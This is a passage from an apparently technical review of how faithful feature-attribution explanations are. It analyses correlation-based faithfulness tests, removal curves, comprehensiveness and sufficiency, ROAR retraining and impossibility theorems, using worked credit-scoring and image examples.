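One likely reason is that errors cancel within a sorted group. Suppose a model without interactions has six features with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and output drops of 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5. The correlation between scores and drops is 0.83, and it stays the same if a test removes each possible pair of features in turn. If the test instead removes the two lowest-scoring features together, then the next two, then the top two, the summed scores are 3, 7 and 11, and so are the drops. The correlation is then 1, even though every score is off by one.

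With a cut-off of 0.5, all fifteen methods would fail on random subsets and one would pass on sorted groups. Sorted groups also give bad explanations higher correlations. Deconvolution, an early method, produced practically the same map whichever class Kavak and Wachinger used it to explain. Its correlation was about zero on random subsets but 0.20 on sorted groups.

The number of random subsets limits what can be concluded from a single photograph. With 100 subsets, a worthless explanation will have a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 about one time in twenty. With 200 subsets, those limits shrink to about ±0.14. Averages over a thousand photographs vary far less, so a study can reliably rank methods whose averages are 0.02 and 0.07, although neither value would be meaningful for a single explanation.

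Caicedo and colleagues found near-zero correlations on images too, for every method they tried. They concluded that a test on single pixels doesn't suit their image methods, which produce heat maps that mark broad regions. They moved the pixel results to a supplement and compared the methods by removing whole patches instead. That is reasonable, but it means they treated correlations as evidence on tabular data and set them aside on images.

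#### Why brain scans scored 0.49

The result on brain scans looks like an exception. Schulze-Weddige and colleagues applied attribution methods to a network that separates bleeding caused by a tumour from other bleeding. They computed the faithfulness estimate by setting one pixel at a time to zero. The best method was GradCAM++, which builds a heat map from a late layer of the network, and it averaged 0.49 over 349 patients.

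The scans were unusual in having a blank background, which probably raised the correlation. Before classification, the software had already set everything outside the bleeding and the swelling around it to zero, so setting a background pixel to zero again produces no drop in output. GradCAM++ also gave the background almost no importance (0.014 on average, against 0.639 for the bleeding and 0.435 for the swelling). A method can therefore reach a good correlation by separating the damaged area from the blank background.

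For example, suppose an image has eight blank pixels and two that show bleeding, and that removing the two lowers the output by 3 and 1. Scores of 1 for both, and 0 for the background, have a correlation of 0.87 with the drops. Scores of 1 and 2, which put the two pixels in the wrong order, still have a correlation of 0.65. The question in the study was whether the network relied more on the bleeding or the swelling. A correlation over the whole image is a weak test of that, and a correlation over the damaged area alone would be a better one.

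### A correlation of 0.89 offered as validation

Karthiga and colleagues propose their model, which estimates the risk of depression from Reddit posts, as a screening aid for clinicians. To test its SHAP scores, they removed the 1, 3, 5 and 10 highest-scoring words and compared the fall in the model's confidence with the total score of the removed words. The correlation was 0.89. They go beyond comparing methods and conclude from this correlation that the explanations are faithful to the model's actual decision-making. They count this faithfulness as one of two criteria for clinical credibility.

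They state no minimum that the correlation of 0.89 had to exceed, and the design makes high values easy to obtain. Each larger set of removed words contains all the words in the smaller ones, so the total score rises with every step. The model's confidence usually falls further too, because more of the text is missing. When the total score and the drop in confidence both grow with the number of missing words, they will correlate even if the scores rank the words badly.

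Suppose a post has ten words with scores of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and that their true effects are exactly the reverse, so that the top-scoring word has an effect of 1 and the bottom one an effect of 10. Correlating the scores with the effects word by word gives −1. Under the cumulative design, the numbers are these:

| Words removed | Total score | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
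| 3 | 27 | 6 |
| 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 |

The correlation between the two totals in this example is 0.89, so a correlation of 0.89 from this design doesn't show whether the scores are good or reversed. The SHAP scores in the study may well have been good. Removing random sets of equal size would have avoided the problem, because every trial would then have the same number of missing words.

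Karthiga and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between the SHAP values of the most important words across ten training runs. This measures stability. A method that always gave the highest score to the longest word would be perfectly stable, even though its scores would not depend on the model.

### Where the words "high" and "good" come from

Schulze-Weddige and colleagues write that correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 typically count as small, medium and high. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed these values for behavioural research, to be used when a field has no better guide of its own. Other writers on statistics reserve "strong" for correlations of about 0.7, where a straight line accounts for roughly half the variance.

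Neither convention was made for judging explanations. A correlation of 0.5 is large in psychology because behaviour has many causes and researchers measure most of them imprecisely. In a faithfulness test, the experimenter changes the features directly, and the model normally returns the same output for the same input. If the model has no interactions between features, correct scores would reach a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.5 may therefore be well below what a good attribution could achieve.

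In the brain-scan study, the average correlation for GradCAM++ falls just short of "high" on Cohen's bands and well short of "strong" on the stricter ones. The values had a standard deviation of 0.15 between patients. If they follow a bell curve, nearly half the explanations are above 0.5 and about one in ten is below 0.3, so the label for the average is a poor guide to the explanation of a particular patient's scan.

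Software can attach such words to a value automatically. The documentation of CrucibleXAI, a toolkit for explaining models, shows a faithfulness score of 0.87 labelled "Good", without justifying the label or stating what range of scores it covers. Another example there describes a score of 1.0 as perfect faithfulness for a model with two features. With only two features and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so a random ranking would score 1 half the time.

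None of these works justifies a minimum faithfulness correlation, and Schulze-Weddige and colleagues state that no established threshold exists for a "good" explanation. This is a handful of recent works, chosen without a systematic search, so a convention may exist in a field they don't cover. But two of the works most likely to need a convention, one that prints verdicts and one that advises clinicians, cite none.

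### Three positions on cut-offs

#### One cut-off for everything

The reported values are strong evidence against a fixed cut-off, even though a user could apply one without knowing the literature. On random subsets of pixels, a cut-off of 0.5 would reject every method that Kavak and Wachinger tried, including the one that came first on most of their other measures. On tabular data, a cut-off of 0.7 would accept feature ablation in every group of models, largely because the method performs the same operation as the test. Users could also pass more easily by grouping features, removing them cumulatively or averaging the scores before correlating them.

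A rule that fixed all those settings as well as the cut-off would stop people from choosing an easy test. But 0.5 would still not be equally demanding for a table with four features and a photograph with 150,528 pixel values.

#### Ranking the methods

Saifullah and colleagues rank the 13 methods separately for each combination of dataset and model, then average the ranks. They use ranks rather than correlation levels because the values vary in scale from one combination to another, and averaging them would let some combinations dominate. On the photographs, for example, the best method's correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.34 depending on the images and the network.

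Saifullah and colleagues also found that the methods ranked similarly whether the test removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, and suggest that one subset size may be enough. But in the sepsis results of Bhatt and colleagues, the order changed substantially between subsets of 10 and 20. The studies differ in many ways, including the number of features. Saifullah and colleagues also grouped their inputs into whole words and image patches, and averaged ranks over many datasets, which would smooth out changes on any one dataset.

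Differences in rank should be tested for statistical significance, and Saifullah and colleagues found that many were not significant. Rank also doesn't show how high a correlation is, because a method can come first with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.09.

This becomes a problem when people go on to use the winner's explanations. Schulze-Weddige and colleagues say that they needed no threshold because they only wanted the most effective of seven methods. They then used its heat maps to conclude that the network relies on relevant features of the scan rather than incidental associations. For that conclusion the heat maps have to be accurate enough, and being the best of seven doesn't guarantee it. (The blank background had in any case prevented the network from using anything outside the damaged area.)

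#### A cut-off for each task

In *From Principles to Practice*, Hassan, Sardar and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify crops from satellite images and to grade the risk of urban flooding, and required the models to meet criteria for privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability. An algorithm derives the threshold for each criterion from a reference distribution on the same dataset, then chooses the configuration whose worst result clears its threshold by the widest margin. The models met all twelve criteria across the two tasks.

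The explainability score that Hassan and colleagues report measures whether the attributions over time agree with known seasonal events. It rose from 0.41 to 0.857 for crops and reached 0.82 for floods. The score is not a faithfulness correlation, and such agreement is closer to plausibility. If a model relied on an artefact in the images, a faithful explanation would show the artefact and get a low score. Hassan and colleagues check faithfulness separately, by deleting and inserting parts of the input.

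A bank could still adapt their procedure to the faithfulness correlation. It might compute the correlation for many random explanations of its own model, with its own baseline and subset size, and require a real explanation to score higher than nearly all of them. Unlike a cut-off of 0.5 taken from elsewhere, this cut-off would reflect the number of features and the number of draws.

The cut-off would depend mostly on the reference distribution, however, and a lenient distribution would give a lenient cut-off. An algorithm that searches for passing configurations will also tend to find them, so the twelve passes are weak evidence that the thresholds were strict. A bank would do better to set its cut-off on one group of applicants and test its explanations on another.

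Some models may have too few features for any correlation cut-off to be useful on a single explanation. The bank's model has three, and random scores would rank them correctly one time in six. Even a rank correlation of 1 would therefore be poor evidence that the letter to one applicant was faithful, and the bank would have to test larger changes, more baseline values or more applicants.

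## Mathematical results on what a given correlation guarantees

A bank whose model had more features could rule out luck as the cause of a high correlation, but it would still need to know what the correlation guarantees. Part of the answer follows from the correlation formula, and part follows from theorems about how much any set of attribution scores can convey.

### What a high correlation leaves open

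At a fixed subset size, multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change Pearson's coefficient. Adding 10 to each score adds 10n to the sum for every subset of n features, and a shift shared by all the trials doesn't affect a correlation. In the model 3a + 2b + c, where removing a, b or c lowers the output by 3, 2 or 1, the scores 13, 12 and 11 therefore have a correlation of 1. The scores 1, 0 and −1 do too, although the negative score for c wrongly implies that c lowers the output.

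Integrated gradients and SHAP rule out some of these cases, because their scores must add up to the total difference from the baseline, which is 6 here. But the scores 5, 2 and −1 also add up to 6, and their correlation is 1 despite the wrong sign for c.

Mixing subset sizes in one correlation helps a little. Over all seven possible removals, the correlation for the scores 1, 0 and −1 falls to 0.48. For 13, 12 and 11 it is still 0.92, because the summed scores and the drops both grow with the number of features removed. Anyone who reads the scores as points of risk needs to check their size with a separate measure, such as infidelity.

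When the correlation is below 1, its square is the share of the variance in the drops accounted for by a straight line that predicts them from the summed scores. At a correlation of 0.7, that share is 49%. The last column below compares the line's typical error with the typical error from always guessing the average drop.

| Correlation | Variance in the drops left unaccounted for | Typical error, relative to guessing the average |
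|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

The middle column also gives an upper limit on the share of tested removals that can miss the line by more than one standard deviation of the drops. The limit is 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and 51% at 0.7. Even this makes the explanation look better than it is, because the applicant receives the scores but not the line.

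A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the explanation identifies the top feature correctly. Suppose six features have output drops of 10, 9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and an explanation scores them 9, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.99, mostly because the explanation separates the two features that matter from the four that don't. This mistake is minor because the two effects are nearly equal. But if the first two features had drops of 10 and 5 and scores of 5 and 10, the mistake would be larger and the correlation would still be 0.71.

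An explanation can also miss a substantial reason and still have a high correlation. If the drops for six features are 10, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, an explanation that scores the first feature 10 and the rest zero misses the second feature but has a correlation of 0.92 with the drops.

#### When the order is guaranteed

For a model without interactions, one can work out how high the correlation must be to guarantee that two features are in the right order. Let g be the gap between their output drops. Any scores that rank the two wrongly, or tie them, satisfy

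$$r \le \sqrt{1 - \frac{g^2}{2\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)^2}}$$

The scores that reach this limit match every drop exactly, except that they give the two features the average of their drops.

In the bank's first model, replacing the refused applicant's income, missed payments and debt with the reference values lowers her score by 10, 20 and 2 points. A correlation above 0.83 guarantees that the explanation ranks missed payments first, and one above 0.90 guarantees that the letter lists the right two reasons. In the six-feature example with drops of 10 and 9, the correlation must exceed 0.998 to guarantee the right top feature.

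This cut-off has a real justification but is nearly useless in practice. Calculating it requires the output drop for every feature, and anyone who has those drops can rank the features correctly without an explanation.

### What a low correlation leaves open

When features interact, a sound attribution can have a low correlation. Shanklin and colleagues give a credit example with four factors. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley averaging splits the joint effect equally, so the exact scores are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5.

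Replacing one factor at a time with its reference value gives drops of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, since losing either half of the pair removes the whole joint effect. The two factors with the lowest scores have the largest drops, and the correlation is −0.75. With two factors removed at a time, the calculation is:

| Factors removed | Summed Shapley scores | Output drop |
|---|---|---|
| History and credit use | 4 | 4 |
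| History and late payments | 5 | 7 |
| History and inquiries | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Credit use and late payments | 5 | 7 |
| Credit use and inquiries | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |

These six pairs of numbers have a correlation of 0.45. Removing three factors at a time raises it to 0.95. The model, the applicant and the scores stay the same, but the attribution would fail a cut-off of 0.7 at two subset sizes and pass it at the third.

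Using the single-factor drops as scores (4, 4, 3 and 2.5) reverses the pattern, with correlations of 1, −0.34 and −0.92. Both sets of scores are valid. The single-factor drops measure what correcting one entry would achieve, while the Shapley scores divide up the whole difference between the applicant and the reference applicant. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, a letter that lists the two highest Shapley scores would name late payments and inquiries. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it, although correcting it would help her most.

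Combining the subset sizes doesn't give a neutral answer either, because the choice of weights decides which attribution looks better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the factors with the highest Shapley scores maximise a correlation over subsets of all sizes, if the subsets are weighted in a particular way. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three counts twice as much as each pair. Under these weights, the Shapley scores have a correlation of 0.90 and the single-factor drops 0.83.

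#### Redundant features

Now suppose the 4-point penalty applies if either the credit history or the credit use is bad. For an applicant with both problems, the two factors are redundant, since correcting one leaves the penalty in place. If the model had only these two factors, removing either one alone would produce a drop of zero, so the correlation would be undefined. The correlation over pairs would also be undefined, because there is only one pair. The penalty still applies, though, and Shapley scores of 2 and 2 divide it fairly.

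With late payments and inquiries back in the model, the Shapley scores are again 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, exactly as when the penalty required both problems. The correlations now run the other way:

| Factors removed per trial | Penalty requires both problems | Penalty requires either problem |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.75 | 0.95 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Three | 0.95 | −0.75 |

An applicant can't tell from these four scores which model refused her. A longer credit history would lower her log-odds by 4 under one model and change nothing under the other. Here the correlations at different subset sizes contain information that the scores lack, which is a good reason to report all of these correlations.

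### The same scores for models that behave differently

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such ambiguity arises for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

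The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly, for example whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the risk. Call the two possible behaviours A and B. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly recognises A, and sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly recognises B, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for drawing conclusions from its scores,

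$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small interval the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes ones that combine either local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

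Two models with a single feature show how the proof works. Let the feature's value be 1 and its baseline 0. The first model outputs the feature itself. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, reaching 1 when the feature is 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, because both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. But increasing the feature slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

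Both scores are perfectly faithful by the removal test, since setting the feature to zero lowers either output by exactly 1. If a model is a sum of many such functions, a complete and linear method has a correlation of 1 at every subset size for which the correlation is defined, whatever the slopes at the input. The theorem therefore allows a correlation of 1, but even that guarantees nothing about the effect of a small change to the input.

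SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity together, so Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But satisfying these two requirements doesn't make the scores useful for this question.

#### How often it matters

Because a worst case over all models might be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average over one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$ at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They put the chance that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50%, but this chance depends on the baseline. For n = 2, widely spread baseline values centred on zero give at least 28%, while a single baseline value of 0.8 gives about 2%, because 0.8 is close to the input of 1.

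They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets (including one of credit applications) and three image datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether the scores showed which direction to change the feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on images, though that test was severe because it was applied to individual pixels.

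These experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice. They also support choosing a method to suit the question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to small enough changes, a task at which complete and linear methods can fail. A method may therefore score lower on a correlation computed by setting features to zero and still be the better guide to small changes. Switching from one complete and linear method to another is less promising, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

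Another response is to test the model directly. If the bank wants to know whether a higher income would help, it can raise the income and run the model again. For models whose output cannot change faster than their input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this method works for specific questions but becomes impractical for describing the model in general.

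#### Limits on the model's complexity

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how simple a model must be for its explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when depth is limited.

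SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A tree of unlimited depth can enclose any finite set of other inputs in tiny regions that avoid all such inputs, and make any predictions there without changing the scores. A tree of limited depth has too few branches to do this. Similarly, gradients become informative when the model's slope can change only at a limited rate.

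SHAP is also uninformative for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth. These models have no interactions, so SHAP scores exactly match the effect of removing each feature, when removing a feature means averaging over the data. An explanation can therefore have a correlation of 1 and still give no information about how the model treats other applicants.

The positive results are weaker than they sound, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes even one pattern of predictions with any positive probability. Excluding one pattern may be far too little to act on. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with information about the model's simplicity or stability. For example, a bank that limits the depth of its decision trees could state that limit next to the correlation.

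### No explanation fits every kind of change

Bilodeau and colleagues' result concerns small changes near the input, while Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, compare different kinds of change. They show that eight common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model to the real one over some neighbourhood, meaning a set of altered inputs and their probabilities. Kernel SHAP alters the input by setting random groups of features to zero, while SmoothGrad adds a little random noise to every feature and averages the gradients over the resulting copies.

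Let D be the largest error of the simple model that comes closest to the real one over all possible inputs. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its largest error is at least D. The explanation is itself a simple model, so its error must be at least D on some input, and its largest error is therefore at least D on any neighbourhood that contains that input.

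The credit model which applies its penalty only when both problems are present has errors of this kind. Replacing the history, the credit use or both lowers the log-odds by 4 in each case. The scores that come closest to predicting all three drops are 8/3 for each factor, and their predictions miss each drop by 4/3.

If the model is linear, D is zero and the theorem is vacuous. The theorem also does not imply that anyone cares about the bad neighbourhood. For example, a bank that only compares applicants with its reference applicant may not mind if its explanations fail under random noise.

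In experiments, Han and colleagues found the same conflict that Picard and colleagues proved for linear models, between setting features to zero and adding noise. On a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients were better at identifying unimportant features when the test zeroed features, and the gradient and SmoothGrad were better when it added noise. An explanation that meets a cut-off on the correlation is therefore certified only for the kind of change used in the test.

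Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the model exactly whenever the model is simple enough. For continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME that adds continuous noise) recover a linear model's coefficients, while the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This difference is a poor reason to reject those five, because the coefficient and the product answer different questions, as in the example of the two investments.

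### The error that interactions force on single-feature scores

In *Sum-of-Parts Models*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) measure how much error is unavoidable when features interact. Their simplest model has $d$ features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if all of them are 1. For every subset of features, they take the gap between the summed scores and the drop in output when those features are removed, then add up the gaps. For up to 20 features, they calculated the smallest total that any scores can achieve and found that it grows roughly as $e^{0.66d - 1.16}$. They conjecture that this exponential growth continues beyond 20.

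For this model it does, and for an even number of features one can write down the exact minimum:

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$$

Equal scores of 2/d reach it. With 20 features, the total is 184,755.

The total error is summed over all 1,048,576 subsets of the 20 features, and the average error is only 0.18. As features are added, the total grows exponentially while the average shrinks, so the exponential growth is weak evidence against attributions in general. The errors on small removals are stronger evidence, because people ask about small removals most often. Removing any one of the 20 features lowers the output by 1, but its score predicts a drop of 0.1. The correlation would not reveal this problem, because every removal produces the same drop and the coefficient is therefore undefined.

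You et al. also consider the reverse test, which starts from a blank input and adds features. For a single product, an explanation that scores every feature zero is wrong only when all the features are present, so it nearly passes, with a total error of 1, despite having no content. For two overlapping products, the smallest possible total error again appears to grow exponentially, but with 18 features, all-zero scores have a total error of 128 over 262,144 subsets, or 0.0005 on average. A low average error can therefore simply mean that the output rarely changed during the test.

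They attribute these failures to "highly correlated features", but "interacting features" is the better term because the calculations use no data in which features could be correlated.

#### Scores for groups

Their remedy is to score groups of features as well as single ones. For the credit model that applies its penalty only when both problems are present, the scores are 4 for history and credit use as a pair, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. These scores predict every drop exactly if removing either member of the pair cancels the pair's score. When either problem is enough for the penalty, exact predictions require scores of 4 for history, 4 for credit use and −4 for the pair, which are correct but would confuse most applicants.

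You et al. prove that a polynomial whose terms involve m different groups of features needs at most m group scores. This number is small if the polynomial has few interactions, but can approach the number of feature subsets if there are many. They also train image classifiers that predict from such groups, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 91.6% to 88.8%.

Other papers explore similar extensions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) proposes adding a few terms for pairs of features to linear explanations. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) develops provable explanations for models built from explicit interaction terms, but these explanations are still hard to compute when the model has many interactions among large groups of features.

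### When the bank retrains its model

All these results concern a single trained model. Suppose a bank's data include both monthly and yearly income, which carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on monthly income, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies on yearly income. Correct scores would have a correlation of 1 for each model, but would rank the two features in opposite orders for the two models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ordering every pair of features). A bank that retrains its model every month would have to test its explanations again each time, and an applicant refused twice for the same reasons might receive two different letters even though both were faithful.

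## Tests that replace the correlation with removal curves, retained evidence or retraining

A correlation depends on every removal in the test, including many that no reader cares about. An applicant who receives a refusal letter mostly wants to know whether the listed reasons drove the decision. Several tests check this more directly by removing the features with the highest scores, or keeping only those, and measuring how the output changes.

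### Removal curves

The deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. For the model f = 3a + 2b + c, with all three features at 1, the scores 3, 2 and 1 give the order a, b, c, and the output falls from 6 to 3, then 1, then 0. The area under this curve is the deletion score, and a smaller area means a better explanation. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues introduced in 2016, averages the drops instead:

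$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after the first k removals, and L is the number of removals. The AOPC is 3.5 for the correct order, 2.5 for the reverse order, and 3 on average over all possible orders.

The insertion test starts instead from an input that contains only baseline values and restores features, highest score first, so a faithful explanation makes the output rise quickly. The insertion and deletion tests give the same information for a model without interactions, but they can disagree sharply when features interact. One example is the credit model in which either a bad credit history or bad credit use is enough for the 4-point penalty, late payments add 3 points and inquiries add 2.5. Suppose an explanation for an applicant with all four problems ranks history first, then late payments, inquiries and credit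 use. Restoring the features in that order raises the output by 4, 3, 2.5 and 0, which no other order can beat. Deleting them in the same order lowers it by 0, 3, 2.5 and 4, which is almost the worst possible result.

These curves use only the order of the scores, so scores of 300, 2 and 1 give the same curve as 3, 2 and 1. They also depend on the scale of the model's output. An AOPC of 3.5 is the best possible for the small model but impossible when the output is a probability. Unless the curves are normalised against the best and worst attainable orders, they can rank methods on one model but can't provide a cut-off.

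### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models by DeYoung and colleagues, measures how far a model's predicted probability falls when the top-ranked words are removed (comprehensiveness) and when only those words are kept (sufficiency). Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 0.40 without the words that the explanation ranks highest, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. If it is 0.85 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed those words, and low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means they are nearly enough on their own. Researchers usually average each measure over several list lengths, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

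*ERASER* offers the two measures as a "reasonable means of comparison" but sets no minimum score, and it calls measuring faithfulness a topic for more research. For a two-class model, one possible cut-off is whether the decision changes. In the example, the review would become negative without the listed words and stay positive with them alone. This test is easy to understand and suits a letter that lists reasons, but longer lists pass more easily, so it would also need a limit on length.

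For tabular data, a similar pair of measures shifts features slightly instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in output when small random noise shifts the top k features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average for the remaining features. PGI should be high and PGU low. Suppose the noise shifts each feature of the small model up or down by 0.1. If the explanation ranks a first, PGI is 0.3 and PGU is 0.2. If it wrongly ranks c first, they are 0.1 and 0.3. Doubling the noise would double all four numbers, so neither measure has a natural cut-off. Both also test small changes, which favours gradient methods and makes little sense for a feature such as missed payments, which can change only by whole numbers.

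### When the drop comes from a strange input

Most of these tests treat a drop in output as evidence that the removed features mattered, but the output may also fall because removing features makes the input unnatural, as when a photograph's main pixels are turned grey or a sentence loses its key words. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network that classified 76.68% of the originals correctly got only 0.5% of the damaged versions right. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on damaged photographs, it classified 63.53% of such photographs correctly. Most of the information had survived, so the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

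Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that for a particular trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because changing the features changed the output. Their own objection is that people expect importance to come from what the model learned, but the drop can depend on other things. They imagine a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A test removes the word by replacing it with a mask symbol that never occurred in training. Because the model has learned nothing about the symbol, its response depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and every importance score then includes that arbitrary response.

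They propose training models on incomplete texts so that the removals in a test resemble the training data. To each training batch, they add a copy of every text with the same label but most of its words removed at random. This lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When a test then removes random words, these models are up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The choice of replacement rule makes a difference of more than 10 points for some ordinary models, but almost none for these.

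The new training also changes the measures. The table gives comprehensiveness, multiplied by 100, for two ways of choosing words. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best result.

| Task | Words chosen by | Ordinary model | Model trained on removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
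| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | Random search | 87.4 | 84.6 |

With a cut-off of 50, LIME would pass on the ordinary BoolQ model and clearly fail on the one trained on fragments. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to unnatural inputs, which make it easy to find some set of words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. That is probably part of the reason, but a model trained on fragments may also have learned to rely on many words at once, in which case removing a few really does matter less. The fall of up to 24 points is therefore an upper estimate of the distortion from unnatural inputs.

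Someone can exploit this problem deliberately to pass a test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) combined a classifier with a detector for missing words, so that the system could treat shortened texts differently. The system's accuracy on whole texts stayed the same. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.09 to 0.73. On a set of medical abstracts, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. If a regulator required a comprehensiveness of 0.5, a lender could comply by changing how its model treats applications with features removed, which real applicants don't submit.

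### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It takes these steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, for example the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

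They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

On all three datasets of photographs and at every level of removal, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a third basic method did worse than a random choice of pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

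ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't provide a cut-off for one explanation. It also tests a different model from the one that produced the attributions. Suppose a bank's model uses monthly income and ignores the redundant yearly figure. A faithful attribution gives monthly income a high score. When that feature is removed, the retrained model uses yearly income instead and loses no accuracy, so the attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest testing many levels of removal, so that accuracy drops once all the redundant features are gone. This helps only if the explanation scores yearly income high enough for the test to remove it, and a faithful explanation need not give a high score to a feature the original model ignores.

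#### Features with negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of the poor performance to how ROAR handles negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it leaves in those with large negative scores, which can be highly informative. Suppose a patch of an image adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to the logit for "bird". The patch is evidence for a kite, but it lowers the probability of "kite" because it raises the logit for "bird" more. Its score for the probability of "kite" is therefore negative, so ROAR leaves it in place, and the retrained network learns to recognise kites from it.

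One result in the original study supports this account. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods, which removes the signs, all of the methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. But squaring didn't explain the much larger advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared.

Cai and colleagues suggest removing features by the absolute value of their scores, or reversing the test by keeping the top features and seeing how well a network can learn from them. They retrain only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual number of passes, which is about a hundred times faster than full retraining. They then measure the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing the top features, and a larger area is better.

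| Data and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| Larger photographs (STL10), EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
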